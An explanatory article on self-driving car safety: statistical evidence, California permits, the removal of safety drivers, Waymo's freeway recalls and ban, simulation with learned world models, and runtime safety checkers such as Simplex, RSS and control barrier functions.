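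Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose gross faults, but it provides very little statistical evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock give the human rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average driver has about a 91% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash, and a driver who crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance.

The justification therefore rests mostly on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The new rules also require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. These events happen often enough to show a change within weeks, and they don't depend on a safety driver's decision to step in.

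A robotaxi company needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), as well as the DMV, before it can charge for rides. In a letter approving a Waymo filing, CPUC (2026) explains that one decision governs pilot rides without fares and a later one governs paid service. The DMV's new rules do not change these requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

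According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver. Cruise lost both its driverless testing permit and its deployment permit. In the year to November 2025, all the companies testing in California together drove just over 9 million test miles, about a thirtieth of what one company would need to pass the test for deaths.

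The DMV can also give a company partial authority by limiting the size of its fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. The engineers of the Munich research van limited their software in much the same way, but here an outside body sets the limits.

### How companies removed the safety driver

Tesla removed its safety monitors in stages that outsiders had to piece together. The first rides without a monitor on board began in Austin in January 2026. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) describes a rider's video that shows the monitors following in separate cars, where they could watch for trouble but couldn't reach the wheel.

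By August, the rides seemed to be fully driverless. The website Robotaxi Tracker logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor on board. The Next Web explains that the data come mainly from riders who log their own trips, so the rides were not a random sample. If they had been, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of rides still had a monitor. The site's creator had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team.

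An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that the software is driving without human help. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) notes that remote human drivers had been connected to some earlier rides that looked unsupervised. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff step in.

The company told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", without defining "notable". That total is lower than the 700,000 paid miles reported for November 2025, so it presumably covers only rides without a monitor. An average human driver would have about a three-in-four chance of driving 380,000 miles without a reported injury, so the claim would be weak evidence even with a clear definition. In August, a passenger filmed one of the cars driving through a line of plastic posts that had been there since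 at least February 2024.

Hyundai-backed Motional removed the drivers from the robotaxis it runs with Uber in Las Vegas on December 2, 2026, nine months after starting public rides. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro announced on November 24 that they had begun testing without drivers in Silicon Valley. Miles (2026) observes in *Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans* that removing the driver shows the companies' confidence but doesn't establish that the car is safer than a human.

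| | Tesla, Austin | Motional, Las Vegas | Uber, Lucid and Nuro, Silicon Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Monitor in the car, then in a chase car for some rides | Public rides with a human behind the wheel | Tests with a safety driver |
| Without anyone in the driver's seat | Some rides from January 2026, apparently all by August | Public rides from December 2026 | Tests from November 2026; paid rides planned for early 2027 |
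| Main limit | A mapped-out part of the city | Downtown, set pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas | Four neighbouring cities |
| Evidence in the announcement or press reports | A mileage total and "zero notable incidents" | No mileage or crash rate | A description of testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads, with no crash rate |

None of this is enough for an outsider to judge whether the decision was right. Nuro's cars at least had to meet California's conditions for driverless testing to get a permit. Texas has no comparable permit system, so the public there depends much more on what Tesla chooses to publish.

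Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. Asianet Newsable reports that the company launched it in Austin and then in Dallas in November. If the software proves unreliable, Tesla can't put a safety driver back in the car, so it would have to restrict the service, rely on remote staff, or take the cars off the road.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo treated freeways as a separate step. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (quoted in Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Higher speeds leave less time to correct mistakes or get outside help. At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres per second, so if a remote worker takes ten seconds to respond to a request for help, the car has already travelled more than 300 metres.

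In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. In six cases they drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, and in seven they drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco area. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and began returning to freeways on July 29, first in Phoenix.

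The fix didn't prevent further incidents. Waymo's later filing lists eight in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On November 5, the three cars mentioned earlier entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

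On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited new incidents that occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept its driverless service on city streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

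On November 20, Waymo announced two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning officers directing traffic by hand. It had completed the update for hand signals on November 6 but had not finished a remedy for the freeway problem. However, Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, interviewed in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), said that a fix for the freeway problem had already gone out. The ban has no end date, and Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

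Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and no car hit anything, so these incidents would not change Waymo's crash record. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act. A few repeats of the same dangerous mistake were enough to justify taking authority away, because they showed that the system had a fault. Granting authority would need much more evidence, since even millions of miles without an incident could not have ruled out a fault.

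To justify returning to freeways, Waymo could apply the mileage formula to lane closures instead of miles. Its cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. A fleet that seeks out roadworks could realistically reach that number, but the closures would have to vary enough, and Waymo would have to count every takeover near one as a possible failure. The result would cover only closures, so Waymo would have to identify each other unfamiliar hazard and test it separately.

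### Who agreed to the risk?

Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, the workers behind the cones on Route 101 didn't choose to have one drive through their site. Other road users bear part of the risk of an experiment that a company hopes to profit from. California state senator Dave Cortese objected in Baron's report that Waymo was expanding as fast as it could with as little local control as possible, and "risking the ultimate tragedy".

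The usual argument against waiting for more evidence is that people also die during the delay. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 20% safer than average, they would prevent roughly 730 deaths a year. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but warns that public anger after a crash could halt the industry.

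The reply assumes that the cars are safer than average, which is what the evidence is supposed to establish. If they were 20% more dangerous than average, the same arithmetic would give 730 extra deaths. The reply is also weaker for a small fleet than for the whole country. Human drivers covering 200 million miles would be involved in about two deaths, so delaying a fleet that drives that far in a year would directly cause at most about two deaths. The delay would cause more only if it held up the spread of safer cars for years afterwards. A long ban on all driverless driving might do that, but a pause on freeways while Waymo repairs a known fault seems unlikely to.

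Saving lives overall doesn't fully answer the objection about consent either. If a fleet prevented ten deaths among drunk drivers' victims but added one among road workers, the workers would still have a complaint. Human drivers, especially learners, also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and society accepts this under rules that an elected government can change. Permits can play the same role for driverless cars, if the public can see the evidence behind them. Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. Counting "notable" incidents without defining "notable" falls well short of that standard.

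## What does rehearsal in simulation add, and where does it mislead?

Simulation can predict what would happen after actions that are too dangerous to try on the road. But its predictions tend to be least reliable for the actions that developers most want to rehearse.

### Which simulators react to the car?

*Log replay* places a simulated car in a recorded scene and moves all other road users along the paths they actually took. In a hand-built simulator, programmers write the rules for physics and traffic, whereas a learned world model is trained on data to make predictions. Some learned models predict how other road users will move, while others generate the images the car's cameras would record.

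| Type of simulator | Do other road users react? | Does it generate sensor data? |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | No | Usually not; the policy receives the positions of objects |
| Hand-built | Yes, by written rules | CARLA draws artificial camera images; SUMO has none |
| Learned traffic model | Yes, as predicted from recorded traffic | No |
| Learned sensor model | Only as well as the model has learned reactions, unless a separate traffic model supplies them | Yes: camera images and sometimes lidar |

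Developers often combine these types, and may add a reconstruction of a real street, made by fitting many small coloured blobs to recorded images. Software can then draw the street from positions the camera never occupied, though the picture gets worse as those positions get further from the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives this dependence on captured data as the reason for generating sensor data with a learned model instead.

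Every kind of simulation except log replay can show how other road users might respond to an action that no human took, which shadow mode can't. Developers can also add hazards and repeat a moment as often as they like, whereas on a real road the policy gets only one attempt at it. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes first training a policy in 100,000 three-second episodes generated by a learned model, about 83 hours of driving. The policy then made six attempts at each scenario in the CARLA simulator, and training favoured the attempts that scored best.

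### Adding a penalty for crashes

Researchers at Waymo and Google showed early on that simulated practice could improve a policy trained on a large collection of human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their policy drove in log replay, and training maximised

simulated reward + λ × average of log π(a | s) over the human's recorded actions.

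The second term is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, weighted by λ. The reward only penalises danger. At each step, a car loses points if it is within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, for example 0.6 points at a distance of 0.4 metres. The human's actions guide the policy in ordinary scenes, but it learns mainly from the penalties in states that no human recorded.

Lu and colleagues ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

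| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning together | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all scenes, it was no better than imitation in the simulator. It also covered less distance, so some of the added safety may have come from driving timidly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

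Log replay distorted the results too. In 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures that the researchers classified, the car had left the recorded human's path and another vehicle, still repeating its own recording, drove into it when a real driver might have braked. This happened in only six of the 40 classified failures of the imitation policy. A non-reactive simulator can therefore make a policy look worse just for driving differently from the human. It can also make a policy look better, for instance if a recorded driver slowed down for the human and still slows down when the policy drives inconsiderately.

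### World Engine's reactive traffic

*World Engine* (2026) describes a successor that makes the traffic react and tests the result on a production car from the Chinese company Huawei. The method has four stages:

1. A policy trained on human driving plans its way through recorded scenes, and software keeps the ones in which it would crash or leave the road.
2. The software reconstructs those scenes so that it can generate camera images as the car moves along new paths.
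3. A learned traffic model creates variations, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards safety, comfort and progress, and penalises the policy for straying far from its original behaviour.

The study compared several kinds of further training on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. A policy succeeded if it drove for four seconds in a difficult scene without colliding or leaving the road.

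| Further training | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Driving in rare scenes, without the learned traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Driving in rare scenes, with the learned traffic model | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Further training on ordinary scenes did not help with the difficult ones. Synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method but cut progress by 30%, which matters because a car that hardly moves can easily go four seconds without hitting anything. The full method had the highest success rate and kept progress at about its original level.

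The nuPlan test scenes were new to the policy, but the test ran in the same simulator as the training, so any errors in the simulator affected both.

Huawei's base policy had learned from about 80,000 hours of driving. In the company's own simulated tests, the additional training reduced collisions with vehicles cutting in by 45.5%, collisions at intersections by 24.1%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the new policy needed no interventions, compared with one for the base policy.

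The road test is too short to confirm the gains seen in simulation. If the two policies were equally good, a single intervention would have had a 50% chance of happening to the old one. Zero interventions in 200 km shows with 95% confidence only that the new policy needs help less than once every 67 km on such roads.

### What have Waymo and Tesla built?

In February 2026, Waymo announced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the output matches what its cars' sensors would record.

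Engineers can control a simulation by choosing the car's movements, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record in that place. Waymo's simulations include a tornado, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. Because Genie 3 learned from many kinds of video, Waymo can simulate things its own fleet has never encountered.

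One proposed use is to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on. As in the replay of an intervention, the answer depends on how the other driver would have responded, and realistic images don't show that the simulated response is right. The announcement doesn't compare predicted outcomes with real ones or measure how much the model improves Waymo's driving. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations.

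The announcement shows a simulated street submerged in flood water. Three months later, Waymo paused its service in two states because its cars were driving into real floods. Being able to simulate a hazard doesn't ensure that the cars can handle it. The pause doesn't prove that the simulation was inaccurate, however, and Waymo may not have trained its cars on such scenes by then.

Tesla, best known for learning from its customers' driving, also rehearses in a learned simulator. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's technology at a computer vision conference in October 2025, in a talk listed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. According to a summary posted by Sawyer Merritt, Tesla's engineers can add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and rerun old failures to check whether a new version of the driving software avoids them. The simulator runs in near real time,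 so a person can also drive in it. Tesla is applying the same system to its humanoid robot.

These descriptions come from Tesla and don't establish how accurate the simulator is, but they show that the company doesn't regard billions of recorded miles as a complete substitute for rehearsal.

### Why are bad actions hard to predict?

A world model learns the consequences of actions from recorded examples. Recordings of careful drivers include many examples of a car waiting for a long gap, pulling out and clearing the lane, but almost none of a car pulling out into a two-second gap. A model trained on these recordings could therefore learn that cars that pull out get across. When used to simulate pulling out into a two-second gap, it may show the oncoming car slowing down or moving aside, or show the turning car waiting.

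*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem in driving models trained only on real recordings. Given a dangerous path to follow, these models often produced a safe drive instead or distorted the scene. For example, an earlier model called Vista failed to follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road.

To fix this, they added crashes from CARLA, a hand-built simulator. They let one program drive well and another choose its steering and speed at random, which produced 88,000 clips, each 4.9 seconds long. They trained their model on these and about 4.1 million clips of real driving, so the simulated clips made up only about 2% of the total. The real clips supplied realistic streets and traffic, to which the simulated ones added the results of bad driving.

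To test whether the model followed instructions, the researchers gave it paths that human drivers had taken in Waymo's public recordings. They then estimated the car's path from the generated video and measured how far it differed from the requested one. Lower scores are better, but even real video scores 0.58 because the path estimate is imperfect.

| Source of the video | Difference from the requested path |
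|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 |
| New model, without CARLA clips | 1.18 |
| New model, with CARLA clips | 0.86 |
| Real recording | 0.58 |

The new model's error was 54% lower than Vista's. Adding the CARLA clips lowered error by 27%, but much of the improvement over Vista came from other changes to the design. These errors were measured on normal paths driven by humans. For dangerous paths, Yang and colleagues asked people which model's video looked most realistic and followed the path best, and the new model got the most votes. People can recognise a car that ignores its steering command, but they are less able to judge whether an oncoming driver would have braked in time, and there is no real recording of the same event to check against.

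The researchers also used the model to choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. The model generated a video of each policy's plan, and another network, trained on CARLA's record of collisions and other violations, scored it. Used alone, the two policies averaged 47.7 and 47.2 points on *NAVSIM*'s scale. Choosing with the new model gave 74.1 points, or 69.7 without the CARLA clips. Perfect choices would have given 94.2. Choosing with Vista gave 59.2, less than the 66.8 from averaging the two plans.

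The artificial crashes therefore helped the model recognise bad plans, though it still chose wrongly in many scenes. The CARLA simulator's physics may be good enough to simulate a car leaving the road, but its drivers follow programmed rules, so a near miss teaches the model how those simulated drivers react, which may not be how people would.

### How does a policy exploit the model's errors?

A policy training in simulation effectively compares thousands of possible actions and moves towards the ones that score best. An action can score well because it is good or because the simulation is wrong about it.

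Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The errors average zero, but the highest score will exceed that plan's true score by about 12.5 points, because the planner picks the plan with the largest overestimate. With 1,000 plans, the excess rises to about 16 points, even though the chosen plan is no better.

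A consistent flaw is worse, because training can steer the policy towards it every time. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 99 out of 100 ways of turning left, but wrongly predicts that the fastest way is safe. A policy rewarded for speed and safety would learn to use that dangerous way in every turn, while a driver who chose at random would use it in only 1% of turns. The model would still score 99% when tested on random or ordinary driving.

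Developers can make this less likely by keeping the policy close to human driving, where the model has more data. The penalty in *World Engine* is of this kind. In simplified form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the original policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is a standard measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If the original policy pulled out into short gaps 0.1% of the time and the new one does so 90% of the time, KL is about 5.9. Raising an already common choice from 40% to 50% gives a KL of only 0.02. A policy can therefore adjust its ordinary behaviour with only a small penalty, but it needs a large reward to adopt something that humans rarely did.

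The penalty applies to reckless actions and useful new ones alike, so an emergency swerve that no human recorded is penalized as heavily as pulling out into a gap that is too short. Developers use simulation to learn about actions that nobody took, but the penalty, which is meant to protect against the model's errors, discourages those actions. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, a post by the researcher kashyap7x, notes that reinforcement learning in World Engine makes relatively small adjustments and that imitating recorded driving remains the main way to improve the policy.

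Short simulations also limit how far a learned model's errors can accumulate when it makes each prediction from the last. The three-second episodes mentioned earlier have this advantage, but a car turning left can need slightly longer to clear the oncoming lane, so an episode that began as it pulled out would end just before the outcome was known.

Another option is to find the policy's new mistakes and repeat the whole process. In the nuPlan experiments, however, several rounds of training tended to make the policy unstable, possibly because the network was too small to learn the corrections. Another round also can't correct an error in the simulator itself, because World Engine, unlike DAgger, has no expert to label the new states.

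### Does success in the model predict success on hardware?

Robot developers can check a learned simulator more easily than carmakers can, by running the same policy on a real robot and counting its failures. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026), by Yixuan Wang, one of the simulator's developers, describes such a comparison. The simulator predicts camera images from a robot's actions, without programmed physics. The four test tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through a clip, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile of objects.

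The developers tested four kinds of policy at various stages of training, in the simulator and on the robot, from the same starting positions. Policies that did well in the simulator generally did well on the robot too. Wang calls the correlation strong but gives neither a coefficient nor the typical difference between the two success rates. Cao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 for driving, but it is between two kinds of simulated test, so it doesn't show how closely simulated results match real ones.

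Even a perfect correlation between predicted and real success rates would leave the failure rate uncertain. Suppose a model predicts success rates of 90%, 94% and 98% for three policies, but they succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time on the real robot. The correlation is exactly 1, and the model correctly identifies the best policy. But its predictions are wrong by an average of 24 percentage points, and the best policy fails five times as often as predicted.

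The ranking is enough for a developer choosing which version to try next, but deciding whether a robot can work unsupervised requires the failure rate. The ranking may also be less reliable than the correlation suggests if the comparison includes half-trained policies, because almost any reasonable simulator can distinguish a policy that usually drops a mug from one that usually picks it up. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from 99% is much harder, and the differences that matter in driving are far smaller.

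Wang's team also trained policies entirely on demonstrations that people gave inside the simulator. On the real robot, these policies completed the tasks even when someone kept interfering. This is strong evidence that a learned simulator can replace real demonstrations for some tasks. Real data is still necessary, because the simulator learned from recordings of robot interactions. Dropping a mug does little harm, so these recordings can include plenty of bad actions for a robot's world model to learn from.

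### Using a world model to judge real attempts

A world model can also help a robot learn without being used to simulate practice. RECAP uses a value function to evaluate a robot's real attempts. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a world model to that value function. The resulting World Critic Model takes several recent camera images and learns to predict both the final result of the attempt and a compressed description of the next image.

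Training the network to predict the next moment as well gives it more to learn from. A single image of a moving object may not show which way it is going, and a label of success or failure at the end gives little information about what happened along the way. To predict the next moment, the network has to detect motion and contact. In simulated tests, giving the value function more images without training it to make this prediction was not enough.

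Fei and colleagues then used it on a real robot arm for tasks including folding cloth, cleaning a stove and picking up sushi from a moving belt. The robot started with 100 demonstrations per task and then made eight rounds of 50 attempts. The table shows the combined results of 50 tests on each of seven tasks.

| Robot-control model | Demonstrations only | Standard reinforcement learning | With the World Critic Model |
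|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95 of 350 (27%) | 167 of 350 (48%) | 199 of 350 (57%) |
| π0.5 | 152 of 350 (43%) | 220 of 350 (63%) | 255 of 350 (73%) |

For π0.5, the standard method was RECAP, and the gains over it ranged from one extra success in 50 with a banana to 11 with a carrot. The total gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the tests, though a second training run might give a different result. The two value functions also differed in more than the added prediction, so the robot tests alone don't show how much of the gain came from that prediction.

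A wrong prediction does less harm here than in a simulator. The critic may give a bad movement a high score, and the policy may then learn it, but the robot makes its next attempts in the real world, where a dropped carrot counts as a failure whatever the model predicted. The robot does have to make those attempts, which is acceptable when handling carrots and sushi but not when driving into short gaps in traffic.

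### Simulation first or real data first?

The best evidence for putting simulation first is that more ordinary driving data helps so little with rare dangers. In *World Engine*, a policy trained on 50,000 recorded scenes and then in simulation did better than one trained on 103,000 recorded scenes. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that matching the simulation-trained policy's closed-loop gains with recordings alone would take roughly ten times as much data. Even if that estimate is too high, developers can't sensibly wait for a fleet to have enough real crashes to learn from.

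All the successful driving systems described here began with real data. Lu and colleagues' policy trained on reward alone covered only 71% of the human's distance and failed more often overall than plain cloning. World Engine needs real drives to find its difficult scenes, so it can't discover a type of hazard that nobody has recorded. Its traffic model is also weakest with pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can hurt most easily. Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes after billions of simulated miles.

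Some researchers combine real driving data with simulation. In *Learning to Drive via Real-World Simulation at Scale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) train on real and simulated driving together and report better robustness across several kinds of planner. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, builds simulators from recordings of human driving and trains its policy in them. One of these simulators is a learned world model.

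Whether simulation or real practice should come first depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone has already identified it. For a robot folding towels, real practice is cheap and always shows what actually happens, so simulation has to save a lot of time to be worthwhile. For a car, the case for simulation is stronger once a dangerous mistake is known. Waymo could simulate thousands of closed lanes, varying the cones, lighting and traffic, and train its cars to stay out of them. But it would need to test the cars on real closures to prove that the training had worked, unless it had first shown that its simulator gets the failure rate right.

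## Where does a world model fit among the other layers of protection?

A world model can be useful before anyone has shown that it predicts failure rates accurately, if other layers of protection catch its mistakes. Engineers therefore need to know what each layer can detect, what assumptions it depends on, and which mistakes several layers would share.

### What is each layer for?

| Layer | Question it helps to answer | Main gap |
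|---|---|---|
| Real data | What happens? | Actions that nobody has taken |
| World model | What would happen if the machine did this? | Whether the action is allowed |
| Policy | What should the machine do now? | Situations unlike its training |
| Runtime safety checker | Is this command allowed? | Hazards that no rule covers |
| Human supervisor | Is something wrong that nobody specified? | Fast events, and lapses of attention |
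| Limits on speed, force and place | How bad can it get? | Whether an accident happens at all |

Real data and the world model are mostly used before the machine moves, while the other layers act during movement. Of these layers, the runtime safety checker, which can block or replace an unsafe command, has the most developed theory. Three designs show what it can guarantee.

### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

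Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s so that engineers could use complicated control software without proving it correct. The machine has two controllers. One is capable but hard to verify, like a learned policy, and the other is simple enough to analyse fully. A small decision program leaves the capable controller in charge as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true.

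Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 15 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs 18.8 metres to stop. If the decision program runs ten times a second, it must also allow for what the policy might do before the next check. If the policy accelerated at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the car would travel 1.5 metres and then need 19.5 metres to stop, so the program has to switch to the simple controller while the lorry is still 21 metres away.

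This works however bad the policy is, but only if the car measures the distance correctly and brakes as hard as expected. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 28 metres to stop, so switching at 21 metres is too late. The simple controller must also bring the machine to a safe state. Stopping is safe for most robot arms, but another vehicle hit the Cruise car after it stopped in an intersection.

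### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: keeping a provable distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

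One rule is not to hit the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate by at most a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The formula adds up how far the rear car could travel before stopping and subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance.

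Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. If the gap gets shorter, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

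The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap would have been 66 metres, so in the worst case the rear car is 11 metres short. Raising b_max covers more cases but makes the rear car keep a longer gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary and requires 111 metres, which would disrupt normal traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that the required responses can be uncomfortable and use a lot of fuel.

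RSS also assumes that the car's sensors correctly locate everyone on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing subsystems that can detect any object. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, and they claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. Independence makes such a small number plausible. If each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

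### Control barrier functions: the smallest safe correction

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely, whereas a *control barrier function* can be used to adjust it. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. They model the machine's motion as ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the command, f(x) is the motion without a command, and B(x) is the effect of the command. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, every state must have an available command that satisfies

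∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side is how fast h changes under the command, and α is a positive constant. The general definition allows other increasing functions of h. Well inside the safe region, h can fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as the machine nears the edge, reaching zero at the edge. The checker finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the inequality.

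Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 10 cm from a person, and the policy commands the hand's speed directly. Let h be the distance in metres minus 0.1, and let α be 2 per second. The hand may then approach at no more than 2 × (distance − 0.1) metres per second. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second, the checker changes nothing until the hand is 35 cm away. At 20 cm it allows only 0.2 metres per second, and at 10 cm the hand must stop. Cars can't change speed instantly, so their h must also account for stopping distance. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites an early use in adaptive cruise control, by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada in 2014.

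The guarantee depends on the model of the machine's motion. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) gives the standard definition for a system without disturbances. In the example, a person who unexpectedly reaches towards the robot is a disturbance and may close the gap much faster than the checker allows for. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under certain conditions a disturbed machine still stays within a somewhat larger region, so engineers can add a margin if they know how large the disturbances get.

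Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. This can happen when the safety requirement conflicts with what the motors or brakes can deliver, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. The checker's corrections can also make a machine come to rest in the wrong place or circle endlessly, problems that *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses.

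### Level 5's fallback planner

Level 5, a self-driving division that Toyota bought from Lyft in 2021, put a learned policy and a rule-based checker together on the streets of San Francisco. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained the policy on 300 hours of human driving. It produced a planned path, which the checker rejected if

- the car could not follow it smoothly, for example because it required too much acceleration or too sharp a turn;
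- it broke a traffic rule, such as stopping at a red light, or left the drivable surface;
- it came too close to where a separate program predicted that other road users would be.

The checker then generated simple alternatives, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It chose the one closest to the policy's path among those that passed the same checks. This resembles Simplex, but without a proof that a safe alternative always exists.

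Vitelli and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where other road users could slow down to avoid a collision but otherwise followed their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Policy alone | Policy with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (within 5 cm of something) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

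The fallback cut collisions by 95% and increased passive driving by 29.5%. It kept collisions close to zero even for policies trained on much less data, which suggests that developers could test an immature policy on the road sooner. Some of the mistakes it caught came from the training method. The team had added artificial disturbances to teach the policy to recover, and these sometimes caused it not to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

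The remaining failures occurred mostly because the checker did not limit how close the car got to the edge of its lane and did not fully allow for uncertainty about other drivers. In one simulated case, the policy had moved the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance.

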